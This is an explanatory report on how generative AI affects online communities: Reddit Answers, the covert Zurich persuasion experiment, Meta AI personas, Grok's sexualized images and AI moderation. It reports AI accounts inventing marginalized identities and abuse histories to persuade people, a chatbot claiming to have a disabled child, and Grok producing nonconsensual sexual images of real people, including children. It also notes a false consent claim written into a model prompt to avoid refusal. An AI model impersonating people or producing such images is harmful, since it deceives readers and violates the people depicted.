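In October 2025, a healthcare worker posted in the subreddit r/FamilyMedicine, and a link to an AI answer appeared under the post. The answer was titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids," according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The answer suggested kratom, an herbal product that is illegal in some US states and that the Food and Drug Administration links to liver damage, seizures and addiction. According to the worker, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025), the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom.

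The worker then asked Reddit Answers about the medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to sources of help. Another led to a post whose writer said heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain, and encouraged others to switch to it.

Reddit's AI suggested heroin, as headlines reported, but only in response to a question about heroin. Its kratom answer appeared unprompted under a post in a forum for doctors. The worker feared that readers would take such answers as advice endorsed by the subreddit. Moderators of several health forums shared the concern, and they could neither turn the feature off nor flag a bad answer, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*.

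Within days, Reddit stopped showing these related answers on the pages of posts about sensitive topics, but it didn't specify the topics or give moderators a way to opt out. The change didn't affect the answers people got when they searched for themselves. r/FamilyMedicine kept a notice at the top of its page urging members to disregard anything from Reddit Answers.

In the audit, the system tended to pass over personal experience, but here it prominently featured one person's story about heroin. These findings are consistent because the audit describes a tendency across thousands of answers, and plenty of personal comments still got through. When the subject is heroin, a rare failure can also matter more than the system's usual behavior. Goyal and colleagues tested a later version of the feature, so their figures can't show how common such failures were in 2025.

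### How summaries could erode a community's boundaries

Reddit Answers could erode a community's boundaries step by step, although researchers haven't tested the whole chain of events.

Suppose a woman in a small support subreddit for a rare illness writes that she stopped a treatment and felt better. Several members who know her history reply that her case is unusual. Reddit Answers quotes her comment without the replies, next to comments from six other communities. People who don't know her or the group can now read her comment out of context. The subreddit was public, but she may have assumed that only fellow patients would read it.

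Comments can get a very different reception in different forums. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, studied 305,217 comments about six crises between the two countries, from ten subreddits. Reddit marks a comment as controversial when many people vote each way. It marked 11.7% of comments in general forums such as r/worldnews and 4.7% in India-aligned ones, a 2.5-fold difference. Toxic comments were only about 1.1 times as likely as others to be marked. The forums contained different comments by different people, so the figures don't show how the same comment would be received in another forum. But they suggest that where people read a comment affects disagreement more than the comment's toxicity does.

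Some readers then follow the link to the woman's comment in the support group. They arrive in the middle of a thread, probably without having read the rules. Some are patients relieved to have found the group, and others want to tell her she is irresponsible.

Khare and colleagues provide indirect evidence about such visits from 1,560 people who commented both inside and outside their usual group of communities. These people opposed the other country more when they commented outside the group, with an average score of 0.380 compared with 0.342 inside it, but slightly fewer of their outside comments attacked a person or group. People with hard-line views were more likely to comment outside their usual group, and the communities they visited penalized civil outsiders as well as hostile ones.

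The increase is small, and the situation differs from search. These people weren't sent by an AI, and they went to argue about a conflict between two nuclear-armed states, whereas most people who use Reddit Answers want help with a problem. A more typical visitor to a support group might ask a question that members have already answered many times. The study is best read as a warning that contact between opposed communities doesn't automatically soften attitudes, and it is most relevant to groups that already have determined critics.

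Fewer outsiders might come at all, because people who are satisfied with the summary have no reason to open the thread. Rijo reports that Reddit warned its daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 if visits from search engines keep falling. Reddit also planned to start testing a mode that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from copying its content, according to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. Both developments would mean fewer strangers in the support group, but also fewer new patients, and the group needs newcomers to replace members who drift away.

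People can come to treat the summary as the view of the whole group. Suppose a fifth of the comments on a subject describe an unusual experience, and an answer uses five comments. If the system picked comments at random, there would be a 33% chance that it left out the experience entirely. If it were half as likely to pick each comment describing the experience, that chance would rise to 55%. These numbers are invented, because Goyal and colleagues didn't label comments as majority or minority views. But minority views often get fewer votes, and a high score was the strongest predictor of selection, so the system is likely to underrepresent them.

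People reading a full thread would also see the majority view first, but they would see signs of dissent that a summary can remove, such as a long argument halfway down. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries of social-media discussions changed people's impressions of what the majority thought and how balanced the discussion was. Reddit Answers doesn't hide that it is AI, unlike a bot that poses as a member, but readers may still trust its account of a group they have never visited.

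Since July 2026, Reddit's search page has also introduced trending subreddits with AI-written lines based on their descriptions, recent conversations or both, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Moderators write their own description of a subreddit, but a newcomer may now read the AI's version first.

A community can avoid some of this by going private. A Reddit spokesperson said in 2025 that Reddit Answers leaves out communities that are private, marked as adult content or restricted by the company. But going private hurts groups that depend on strangers finding them, and neither a public nor a private subreddit gives members the selective visibility that Payne and colleagues recommend.

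### What nobody has measured

Every step of this argument is more serious for people who face stigma, but Goyal and colleagues didn't measure harm to marginalized groups. None of the 20 advice and support forums they studied is for a racial, religious or sexual minority. The closest are those about mental illness and women's health. They also excluded posts that weren't in English, so their audit doesn't cover communities that write in other languages.

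The researchers also removed personal details from the questions, so the study doesn't show how Reddit Answers responds to someone who asks how to come out to religious parents, or how to deal with a doctor who blames everything on weight. It might find the right small community, or it might return general advice that the person has already tried. The researchers suggest submitting the same question with and without details such as age or gender and comparing the sources. This could show whether such details change which communities the system uses, but people from the groups concerned would still have to judge whether the answers misrepresent them.

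The audit also didn't involve readers, so it can't show whether people trust an answer more than a thread, notice that the personal stories are missing, or visit the communities the answer quotes. To find out, researchers could give some people the threads and others the summary, then ask both groups what the community believes and how much its members disagree.

The audit may soon be difficult to repeat. Goyal and colleagues downloaded the threads through Reddit's public data service, which stopped taking new requests on October 31, 2026. Reddit plans to end the remaining access in March 2027. Researchers will still be able to read the answers, but unless Reddit offers another route, they will struggle to collect the omitted comments on the same scale.

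## What happens when AI speaks as a member of a marginalized group?

Reddit Answers removes almost every "I" from what members write, but other AI systems write in the first person about invented lives. Some have posted as a Black man, a survivor of sexual violence or the parent of a disabled child, in conversations where readers give such people's views extra weight because of their experiences. The most complete record comes from r/changemyview, where researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025.

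### What the Zurich researchers did

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft paper, describes an experiment on how persuasive AI is when people don't know they are reading it. The researchers ran it on r/changemyview, a debate forum where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The researchers trained the third version on older comments that had won deltas.

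For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. An account posted it after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment.

Many of the AI-written comments claimed invented identities and experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives several examples. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one account called itself "a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape" and described an assault at the age of 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" that being Black was a good subject for a "victim game / deflection game." A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also reports accounts posing as a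 surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans.

According to the draft, the personalized AI won a delta on 18% of posts, the generic one on 17% and the one trained on past comments on 9%. Human replies made directly to a post won one about 3% of the time. These figures need some caution because the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. They also randomized only which AI version replied, so the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among the three versions. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or about 8%, which is well above the human rate but less than half the personalized AI's.

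Guessing people's ethnicity and politics was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, and it did not make the AI detectably more persuasive than the generic version. The researchers also did not randomize which comments claimed an identity, so the experiment can't show whether posing as a Black man or a survivor persuaded anyone.

### How often the accounts claimed an identity

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts. The AI claimed an identity in the first person in 42.9% of them. It relied on personal experience as a source of authority in 64.7% and on formal credentials in 3.9%. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

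The 42.9% covers any claimed identity, including a job, so the share that posed as members of marginalized groups must be smaller. The paper doesn't report that share. Earlier research found that most human comments on the forum contain no claim to authority, but those studies used different threads.

The archive doesn't record which version of the AI wrote each comment, so nobody can tell whether personalization produced the false identities. The version trained on past comments may have learned to claim identities by imitating members whose stories were true.

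### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and asked to tell the members. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). On April 26 the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members themselves.

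In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators objected that the researchers had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, experimented on members without their consent, and profiled them. They also accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" the ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without asking the commission. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. They asked the university to discourage publication, apologize publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

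404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that profiled members. The researchers falsely wrote that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," presumably so that the model wouldn't refuse.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks "minimal" and saw no reason to suppress the results. It later promised stricter reviews and consultation with communities.

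Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then gave up on publication. They also apologized in full and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One researcher told a colleague that the team had received dozens of death threats.

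The researchers defended their experiment by arguing that a hostile government or a scammer wouldn't announce its bots, so only an unannounced test could show how people respond to them. They added that participants in lab studies are paid and know they are being watched, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that gets 7,000. The argument for secrecy has some merit, since most students in the Thanksgiving experiment, who knew that AI might take part, suspected it even in threads without any.

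But the researchers could have hidden the AI without giving it a race or a history of abuse, by posting the same arguments with no claims about who was writing. They could also have compared comments with and without such claims, which would at least have produced a finding about impersonation.

The university considered the harm small. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disagreed and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Both views rest on judgment, since neither side measured the harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Nobody had surveyed members before the experiment, so there is no baseline for measuring a change in trust. Logan MacGregor, one of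 the moderators, felt violated but thought the researchers "were well-meaning" and right about the threat.

The draft reports that members never raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. But Reddit's own systems hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts from other users within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

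### The chatbot with a disabled child

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City families asked about school programs for a "2e" child, one who is both gifted and disabled. The top-ranked reply came from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, posting under its own name. Although no one had planned for the chatbot to claim to be a parent, its reply began "I have a child who is also 2e" and praised a particular public school.

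Meta AI told a Facebook parents' group that it had a gifted, disabled child, according to 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* (2024). When a parent replied "What in the Black Mirror is this?!", the chatbot joked about the television series and eventually admitted that it had no children. Someone then removed the comments. Meta said that the technology was new and might not always give the response the company intended. Facebook's help pages said that Meta AI would answer a question in a group if someone tagged it or if nobody had replied within an hour. Group administrators could switch it off.

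The same week, in a group for giving away unwanted items near Boston, Meta AI offered a "gently used" camera that didn't exist, exactly an hour after a member posted a request (Associated Press' *Meta's newest AI model beats some peers*). Fiesler explains both cases in Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbots Are Intruding Into Online Communities*. A language model continues a text with what is most likely to come next. In a support group, the most likely answer begins with personal experience and sympathy, and in a giveaway group it is an offer. GPT-4's invented history of opioid withdrawal probably has the same cause.

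The one-hour rule makes this worse for people in unusual situations. A question about a common problem usually gets a quick human answer, but one about a rare combination of giftedness and disability may wait until one of the few parents who know the subject logs on. The chatbot is therefore most likely to answer the questions that the fewest members have real experience with. This is an inference from the rule, as nobody has published figures on which questions Meta AI answered.

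### Accounts built around an identity

Other AI accounts have a marginalized identity from the start. "Liv," one of several AI characters Meta made in 2023, had an Instagram profile that described it as a "Proud black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller." Gray text on the profile read "AI managed by Meta" (Neowin's *Meta nukes 'Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller' AI account*). In January 2025, Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah published a conversation with Liv, and Meta deleted its AI profiles amid criticism. The company said it was fixing a bug that stopped people from blocking them, according to Fortune (2025).

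In that conversation, Liv described a development team made up almost entirely of white people. Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A "Black Queer Momma"* reports that Liv also claimed to change its backstory based on the ethnicity it perceived in the user. Neither statement is good evidence, because a chatbot usually has no information about who built it and tends to produce whatever answer fits the question.

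"Bush Legend" showed a cheerful, AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren presenting facts about native animals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and had close to 200,000 followers. Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand, ran the accounts, and many followers seemed to think Jarren was real (Guenzler, *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, 2026). Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, called the character "AI generated blackface" and an attempt to earn money and attention from borrowed cultural authority (Te Ao Māori News, *Man behind digital blackface controversy revealed as living in NZ*, 2026).

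Unlike a sexualized deepfake, Jarren does not copy a real person, so there is no single victim to complain, although many people can reasonably feel that he speaks in their name. The evidence on Liv and Jarren comes from news reports and critics' statements, which show that the accounts existed and caused anger but not how common such accounts are.

The cases differ in what the audience knew.

| Case | Did people know it was AI? | What the AI invented |
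|---|---|---|
| Zurich accounts | No | Races, professions, a history of abuse |
| Meta AI in the parents' group | Yes, from the account name | A gifted, disabled child |
| Liv | Yes, if they noticed the gray text | A Black queer mother of two |
| Bush Legend | Many followers apparently didn't | An Aboriginal man |

### Deception

Deception here means leading someone to believe that the speaker is human, or a particular kind of human. The Zurich accounts deceived people in both ways, and people gave them time, personal replies and sometimes a delta that they might have withheld from a machine. Meta AI barely deceived anyone, since its name was on the comment and the parent objected at once.

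The Zurich system did not need the effort a human impostor puts into inventing a character and keeping it up. That effort limits how many people can do it well, whereas another operator could run the system on hundreds of forums. Some people dismiss the case because Reddit is pseudonymous and humans also lie about who they are there, but that doesn't account for this difference in scale.

The deception also wronged people who hadn't replied to the AI. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists the impersonated marginalized groups as victims in their own right, because the AI misrepresented them. These victims could include people who never visited r/changemyview.

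### False testimony

Like GPT-4's invented withdrawal, Meta AI's comment looked like personal testimony but gave readers no evidence, and that would be true even if the school were excellent.

The invented survivor on r/changemyview told a thread about male victims that it wasn't "especially a victim in any real sense of the word" and was tired of demands for equal attention to men. These remarks would have sounded callous from an outsider, but a supposed survivor seemed to have earned the right to make them. Real survivors reading the thread had no way to know that this person did not exist.

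False testimony can push out real testimony. An AI reply at the top of a thread makes a question look answered, so a parent who knows the subject may scroll past. Creators who live off an audience lose out more directly. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* argues that accounts like Bush Legend occupy space that could support Aboriginal people telling their own stories.

All of this is plausible, but nobody has measured it in these cases. The nearest evidence comes from the Chinese counseling site, where human replies got fewer likes after an AI agent arrived but counselors didn't reply any less often. To test displacement in Facebook groups, Meta could take questions that its chatbot answered after an hour and similar questions in groups where administrators had switched it off, and compare how many human replies each got after that point.

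### A flattened picture of the group

An AI persona could give a false idea of the people it imitates even if it is openly labelled and tells no personal stories. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) gives two reasons. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model asked to speak as a blind person draws on what sighted people write about blindness as well as on what blind people write. Models also learn to favor likely answers, so they tend to give one typical reply rather than the range that real members would give.

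The researchers tested this on four language models in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. They asked members of each group to answer questions, asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group, and compared both sets of answers with those of a model given the same identity. For some identities, the model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The model's answers also varied less than the members' did. Giving the model a name associated with a group instead of a label such as "Black woman" reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

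The models are several years old, and the people were answering researchers' questions, not talking to each other on a forum. But persona agents in the 2026 simulations of Reddit threads also sounded more alike than real commenters, so the lack of variety has persisted.

Bush Legend fits the pattern well. Its AI-generated character, Jarren, appears sometimes in ochre body paint and sometimes in khaki, to didgeridoo music, including techno mixes, according to Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. NITV's *No Mob, No Country* (2026) points out that he has no family, Elders or nation. The character is a set of signs that outsiders recognize as Aboriginal, detached from the particular people and places they come from.

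The Zurich accounts may have misrepresented their groups in a different way. The persona of a Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter wasn't a stereotype, since some Black men do oppose it. But direct replies on r/changemyview must challenge the post, and the system chose the reply most likely to change the poster's mind. If a poster argues that racism is widespread, a Black man who disagrees is especially persuasive. A system like this could therefore fill a forum with believable dissenters from every group under discussion and leave readers badly wrong about what most members think. Nobody has counted the opinions in the archive to see whether this happened.

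### Can a persona speak up for people who aren't there?

Some people are missing from a discussion because it is hostile to them or nobody invited them, and an AI persona might make the points they would have made. In the simulated technology threads, for instance, topics such as caring for relatives appeared more often when more agents posed as women. Wang and colleagues accept that a persona may be defensible when taking part could harm real people, or when it supplements them instead of replacing them.

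This is a good argument for raising the concern, but a weak one for pretending to be someone affected by it. An agent can point out that nobody has mentioned people who care for a relative, and ask whether anyone in the thread does, without claiming to have a sick mother. The most that claim could add is the authority of having lived through the problem, which the agent has not. The agent may also get the concern wrong, and if women already seem to be taking part in a forum, its members have less reason to ask why so few women post.

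### What disclosure repairs

An AI label prevents deception if people notice it. It also makes false testimony easier to dismiss, as the New York parent did within one reply, but the AI's comment still takes up the top of the thread and the parent still has no answer. A label doesn't make a persona more accurate. Users could learn from Liv's label that Meta ran the account, but not whether anything Liv wrote resembled the life of a Black queer mother.

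Jaidka and Ahmed similarly argue that disclosure rules aren't enough and that auditors should examine how an AI system builds its credibility. In the parents' group, that would mean asking why the chatbot claimed to have a child when it could have linked to what real parents had written.

Disclosure is less useful when it comes late. r/changemyview's members learned of the experiment about a month after the researchers told the moderators, and up to five months after reading some of the comments. The moderators locked the comments but left them up so that people could read them in context. Anyone who believed the invented survivor and then left the forum may never have learned that the story was false.

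## How does AI change harassment and the moderation meant to stop it?

The Zurich accounts posed as invented people. People also use generative AI to target real individuals, for example by making sexualized pictures of them. Moderators use the same kind of software to find abuse, but some of its mistakes harm the members it is supposed to protect.

### Which abuse becomes cheaper

AI makes more difference to abuse that used to take work, such as insults tailored to one person, than to slurs that take a few seconds to type. The Zurich system profiled people from their posts, and a harasser could use such a profile to choose the insult most likely to hurt. The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer looked up his past work before it wrote about him. These cases show that tailored abuse now takes little effort to produce, but not how many harassers produce it.

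AI has changed harassment with pictures more than harassment with text. Researchers call sexualized AI pictures of real people, made or shared without their consent, "non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery." Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser once had to find a specialized tool, get photographs, make the picture in private and then find somewhere to publish it. Each step took time and presumably put some people off.

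Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, removed most of that effort on X (formerly Twitter). Grok has its own account there, which users can address publicly in a conversation. It could alter a picture already on the site and replied in a public post, so users could make and publish the altered picture with a single request.

### How much Grok produced

xAI gave Grok image editing in December 2025, and interest exploded on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until January 8, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about fourteen times its total for the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual, and Fontana and colleagues, who work at Delft University of Technology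 in the Netherlands, studied a later period.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Images with sexualized depictions of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from December 29 | Images with sexualized depictions of anyone | About 65%, or 3 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% of those in which Grok made an image |

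Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted men and children as well as women, including anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its higher figure doesn't conflict with the newspaper's. SpaceDaily noted that the Center didn't estimate how many of the people pictured had consented.

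The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, and estimated from them that Grok had made about 23,000. With so few images in the sample, chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add further error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of it child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the sample allows. Still, even 19,000 would be more than 1,700 images a day. On January 15, people could still open 29% of the images of children that the Center had found, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

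On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

The 65% and 3% in the table measure different things, so they don't show a fall. The Center counted any picture that looked sexual. Fontana and colleagues had a language model screen 50,041 conversations for explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled, and one person then reviewed every conversation it flagged. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those may have been consensual. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, so the abuse continued after the restrictions, but the researchers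 have no earlier data and can't tell whether it became rarer.

### Who was in the pictures

The model that Fontana and colleagues used classified 80.9% of the people targeted in the confirmed cases as feminine in appearance, and its classifications matched human ones almost perfectly. About 86% of the conversations targeted a single person.

The model classed 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. These shares are rough, because the model was right about a person's public role only 52% of the time, and human readers often disagreed too. The researchers think the share of private individuals is, if anything, too low. The named targets included Musk. The two most frequent were both entertainers, and each appeared in only 28 conversations.

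The abuse was more concentrated among requesters than among targets. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom made about a fifth of the requests. X could have stopped a good deal of it by acting against a few accounts, though more than 40% came from users who appeared in the data only once.

The researchers recorded how feminine or masculine people looked but not their race, religion, sexuality or disability, so their figures can't show whether women from minorities were worse affected. Individual cases show that some users combined sexual abuse with other kinds of hatred. For example, Indicator reports that Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

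Counts like these may also miss pictures that are intimate only by a particular community's standards. For a woman who always covers her hair in public, a photograph edited to remove her headscarf could be a serious violation, even though it contains no nudity. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their readers' idea of what is intimate may have left out such cases.

### What targets do afterwards

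The best measurements of withdrawal after harassment come from Wikipedia and don't involve AI. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) analyzed 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. After a toxic comment, an editor lost an estimated 0.5 to 2 days of activity in the short term and became more likely to leave for good. Wikipedia records every edit, so the study didn't have to rely on editors' own accounts of what they did. But it couldn't assign insults at random, and an editor who was insulted during a bitter dispute may have quit because of the dispute rather than the insult.

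In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed, and 13% said they had stopped using a service. Most researchers can study self-censorship only by asking people about it, because there is no record of a post that was never written. But people may misremember, or blame harassment for leaving a site they were already tired of.

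Evidence of how sexualized images affect the people in them is mostly testimony, with hardly any measurement. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 75 people described the effects of image-based sexual abuse, including isolation and broken relationships. These interviews show how serious the harm can be, but not how many people leave a site because of it. Fontana and colleagues didn't follow up the people whose pictures they found, so their study can't show whether Grok's targets left X, posted less or made their accounts private. Some stayed and objected, including a woman quoted by Conger and colleagues who demanded on January 5 that an image of her be deleted "immediately."

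Traffic figures also can't show whether the people in the pictures stopped using X, because a site can gain visitors even as they leave. On January 6, X's head of product said that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

Some people respond to harassment by moving to a closed space. Payne and colleagues interviewed fat activists who had founded their own communities, though the harassment they described happened before generative AI was common. A private group keeps strangers out of a conversation but protects less well against fake pictures, because an abuser can use a photograph from a member's workplace or a friend's public account.

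### Does AI drive hate raids?

In a hate raid, many accounts flood a person's chat or a community with hateful messages at once. The best-studied wave hit the streaming site Twitch in the summer of 2021. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) combined measurements of the attacks with interviews. The raids disproportionately hit streamers who identified as Black or LGBTQ+, and the most common themes were anti-Black racism and antisemitism. Some raids were targeted attacks driven by hatred, while others looked more like trolling for its own sake.

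The attackers in the hate raids often used bots, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. A bot can fill a chat by pasting one sentence hundreds of times, and the damage comes from speed and volume, not good writing. There is no solid evidence that generative AI drives hate raids now.

Generative AI could make raids harder to stop. Filters recognize a raid partly by the similarity of its messages, and a language model could word each one differently. It could also help accounts look established before an attack, as a moderator of r/news described in 2023. The ChatGPT bots that attacked r/AskHistorians show that AI text can overwhelm a forum's volunteers, but that attack is weak evidence about raids that target people for who they are.

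Platforms' own reports don't separate AI-driven hate from other hate. In October 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on how X handles reports of hateful and terrorist content. X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removes such material. Review speed is an incomplete measure of protection because a moderator can review a report within an hour and still wrongly leave the post up.

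### What the law requires

In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent (official notice reprinted by Hays Post, 2026). Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to give people a way to request removal. They must then take down the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these platform rules, and a platform that doesn't comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

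The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that a "covered platform" is, broadly, any site or app that provides a forum for users' content. A hobby forum run by two volunteers may therefore face the same deadline as X.

Earlier evidence suggests why a deadline might help. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. The company could evidently act fast, and copyright law gave it a reason to. It is uncertain whether the Act has the same effect. Another study they cite followed three forums where people make such pictures and found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity there.

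The European Union has gone further by regulating the tools. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content about people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against making such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). A day after the ban began, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular sites that make fake nudes (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' continued availability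 shows that somebody will have to enforce it site by site.

Regulators have also been slow to decide whether X broke existing rules. Ofcom opened an investigation in January, and by October it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its legal duties. By then, Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said that the people in them hadn't consented. In September, Ofcom gave companies only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

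The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." These assessments may miss a company's most dangerous product if the company can choose which products to include.

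Outsiders struggle to check such reports. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data, so they collected public posts through their own accounts, probably against the site's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization, and that the problem on the site extends well beyond Grok.

The main objection to these laws is that they could also suppress lawful speech. In Minnesota, xAI has sued to block a state ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) considers the apps harmful and thinks people should shun them, but argues that the ban is unconstitutionally broad. A critic of the Take It Down Act told CyberScoop that its fines give platforms a strong incentive to remove whatever anyone reports. Someone who wants to silence a transgender member could report that member's ordinary photographs, and a platform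 might take them down to avoid a fine. That risk is an inference from the incentives, and showing how often it happens would require records of wrongful removals.

### From keywords to a rule's intent

A platform that must handle many reports by a deadline will probably rely on software for at least the first decision. Reddit moderators have long used AutoModerator, which looks for words, phrases or patterns they have listed.

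If a group forbids shaming people for their weight, a filter for the word "fat" would remove a post by a member who is proud of being fat and miss a comment such as "Maybe skip dessert until next summer." A language model takes the rule and the post and estimates whether the post breaks the rule. It can connect the dessert comment to the rule though they share no words. It may also recognize that the first post isn't shaming anyone, if it has learned that people use "fat" in more than one way.

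In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses an AI model to flag posts that may break a community's rules. Moderators still write the rules and choose whether the tool sends a flagged post to them for review, filters it or removes it without any human decision (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of why the tool acted.

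Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and has made it available to new subreddits. It plans a wider release later in 2026, but doesn't consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The number of test communities reflects moderators' interest and doesn't measure how often the tool was right.

The trial on old posts is probably the most useful safeguard, because moderators can see where the model's decisions would have differed from theirs before it affects anyone. It works less well for abuse the forum hasn't seen yet. Also, if moderators have always been too hard on one group of members, a model that makes the same decisions will look accurate.

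A model that judges intent is also limited to the written rule, so moderators would have to tell it about unwritten exceptions, such as the UFO server's channel for trading insults.

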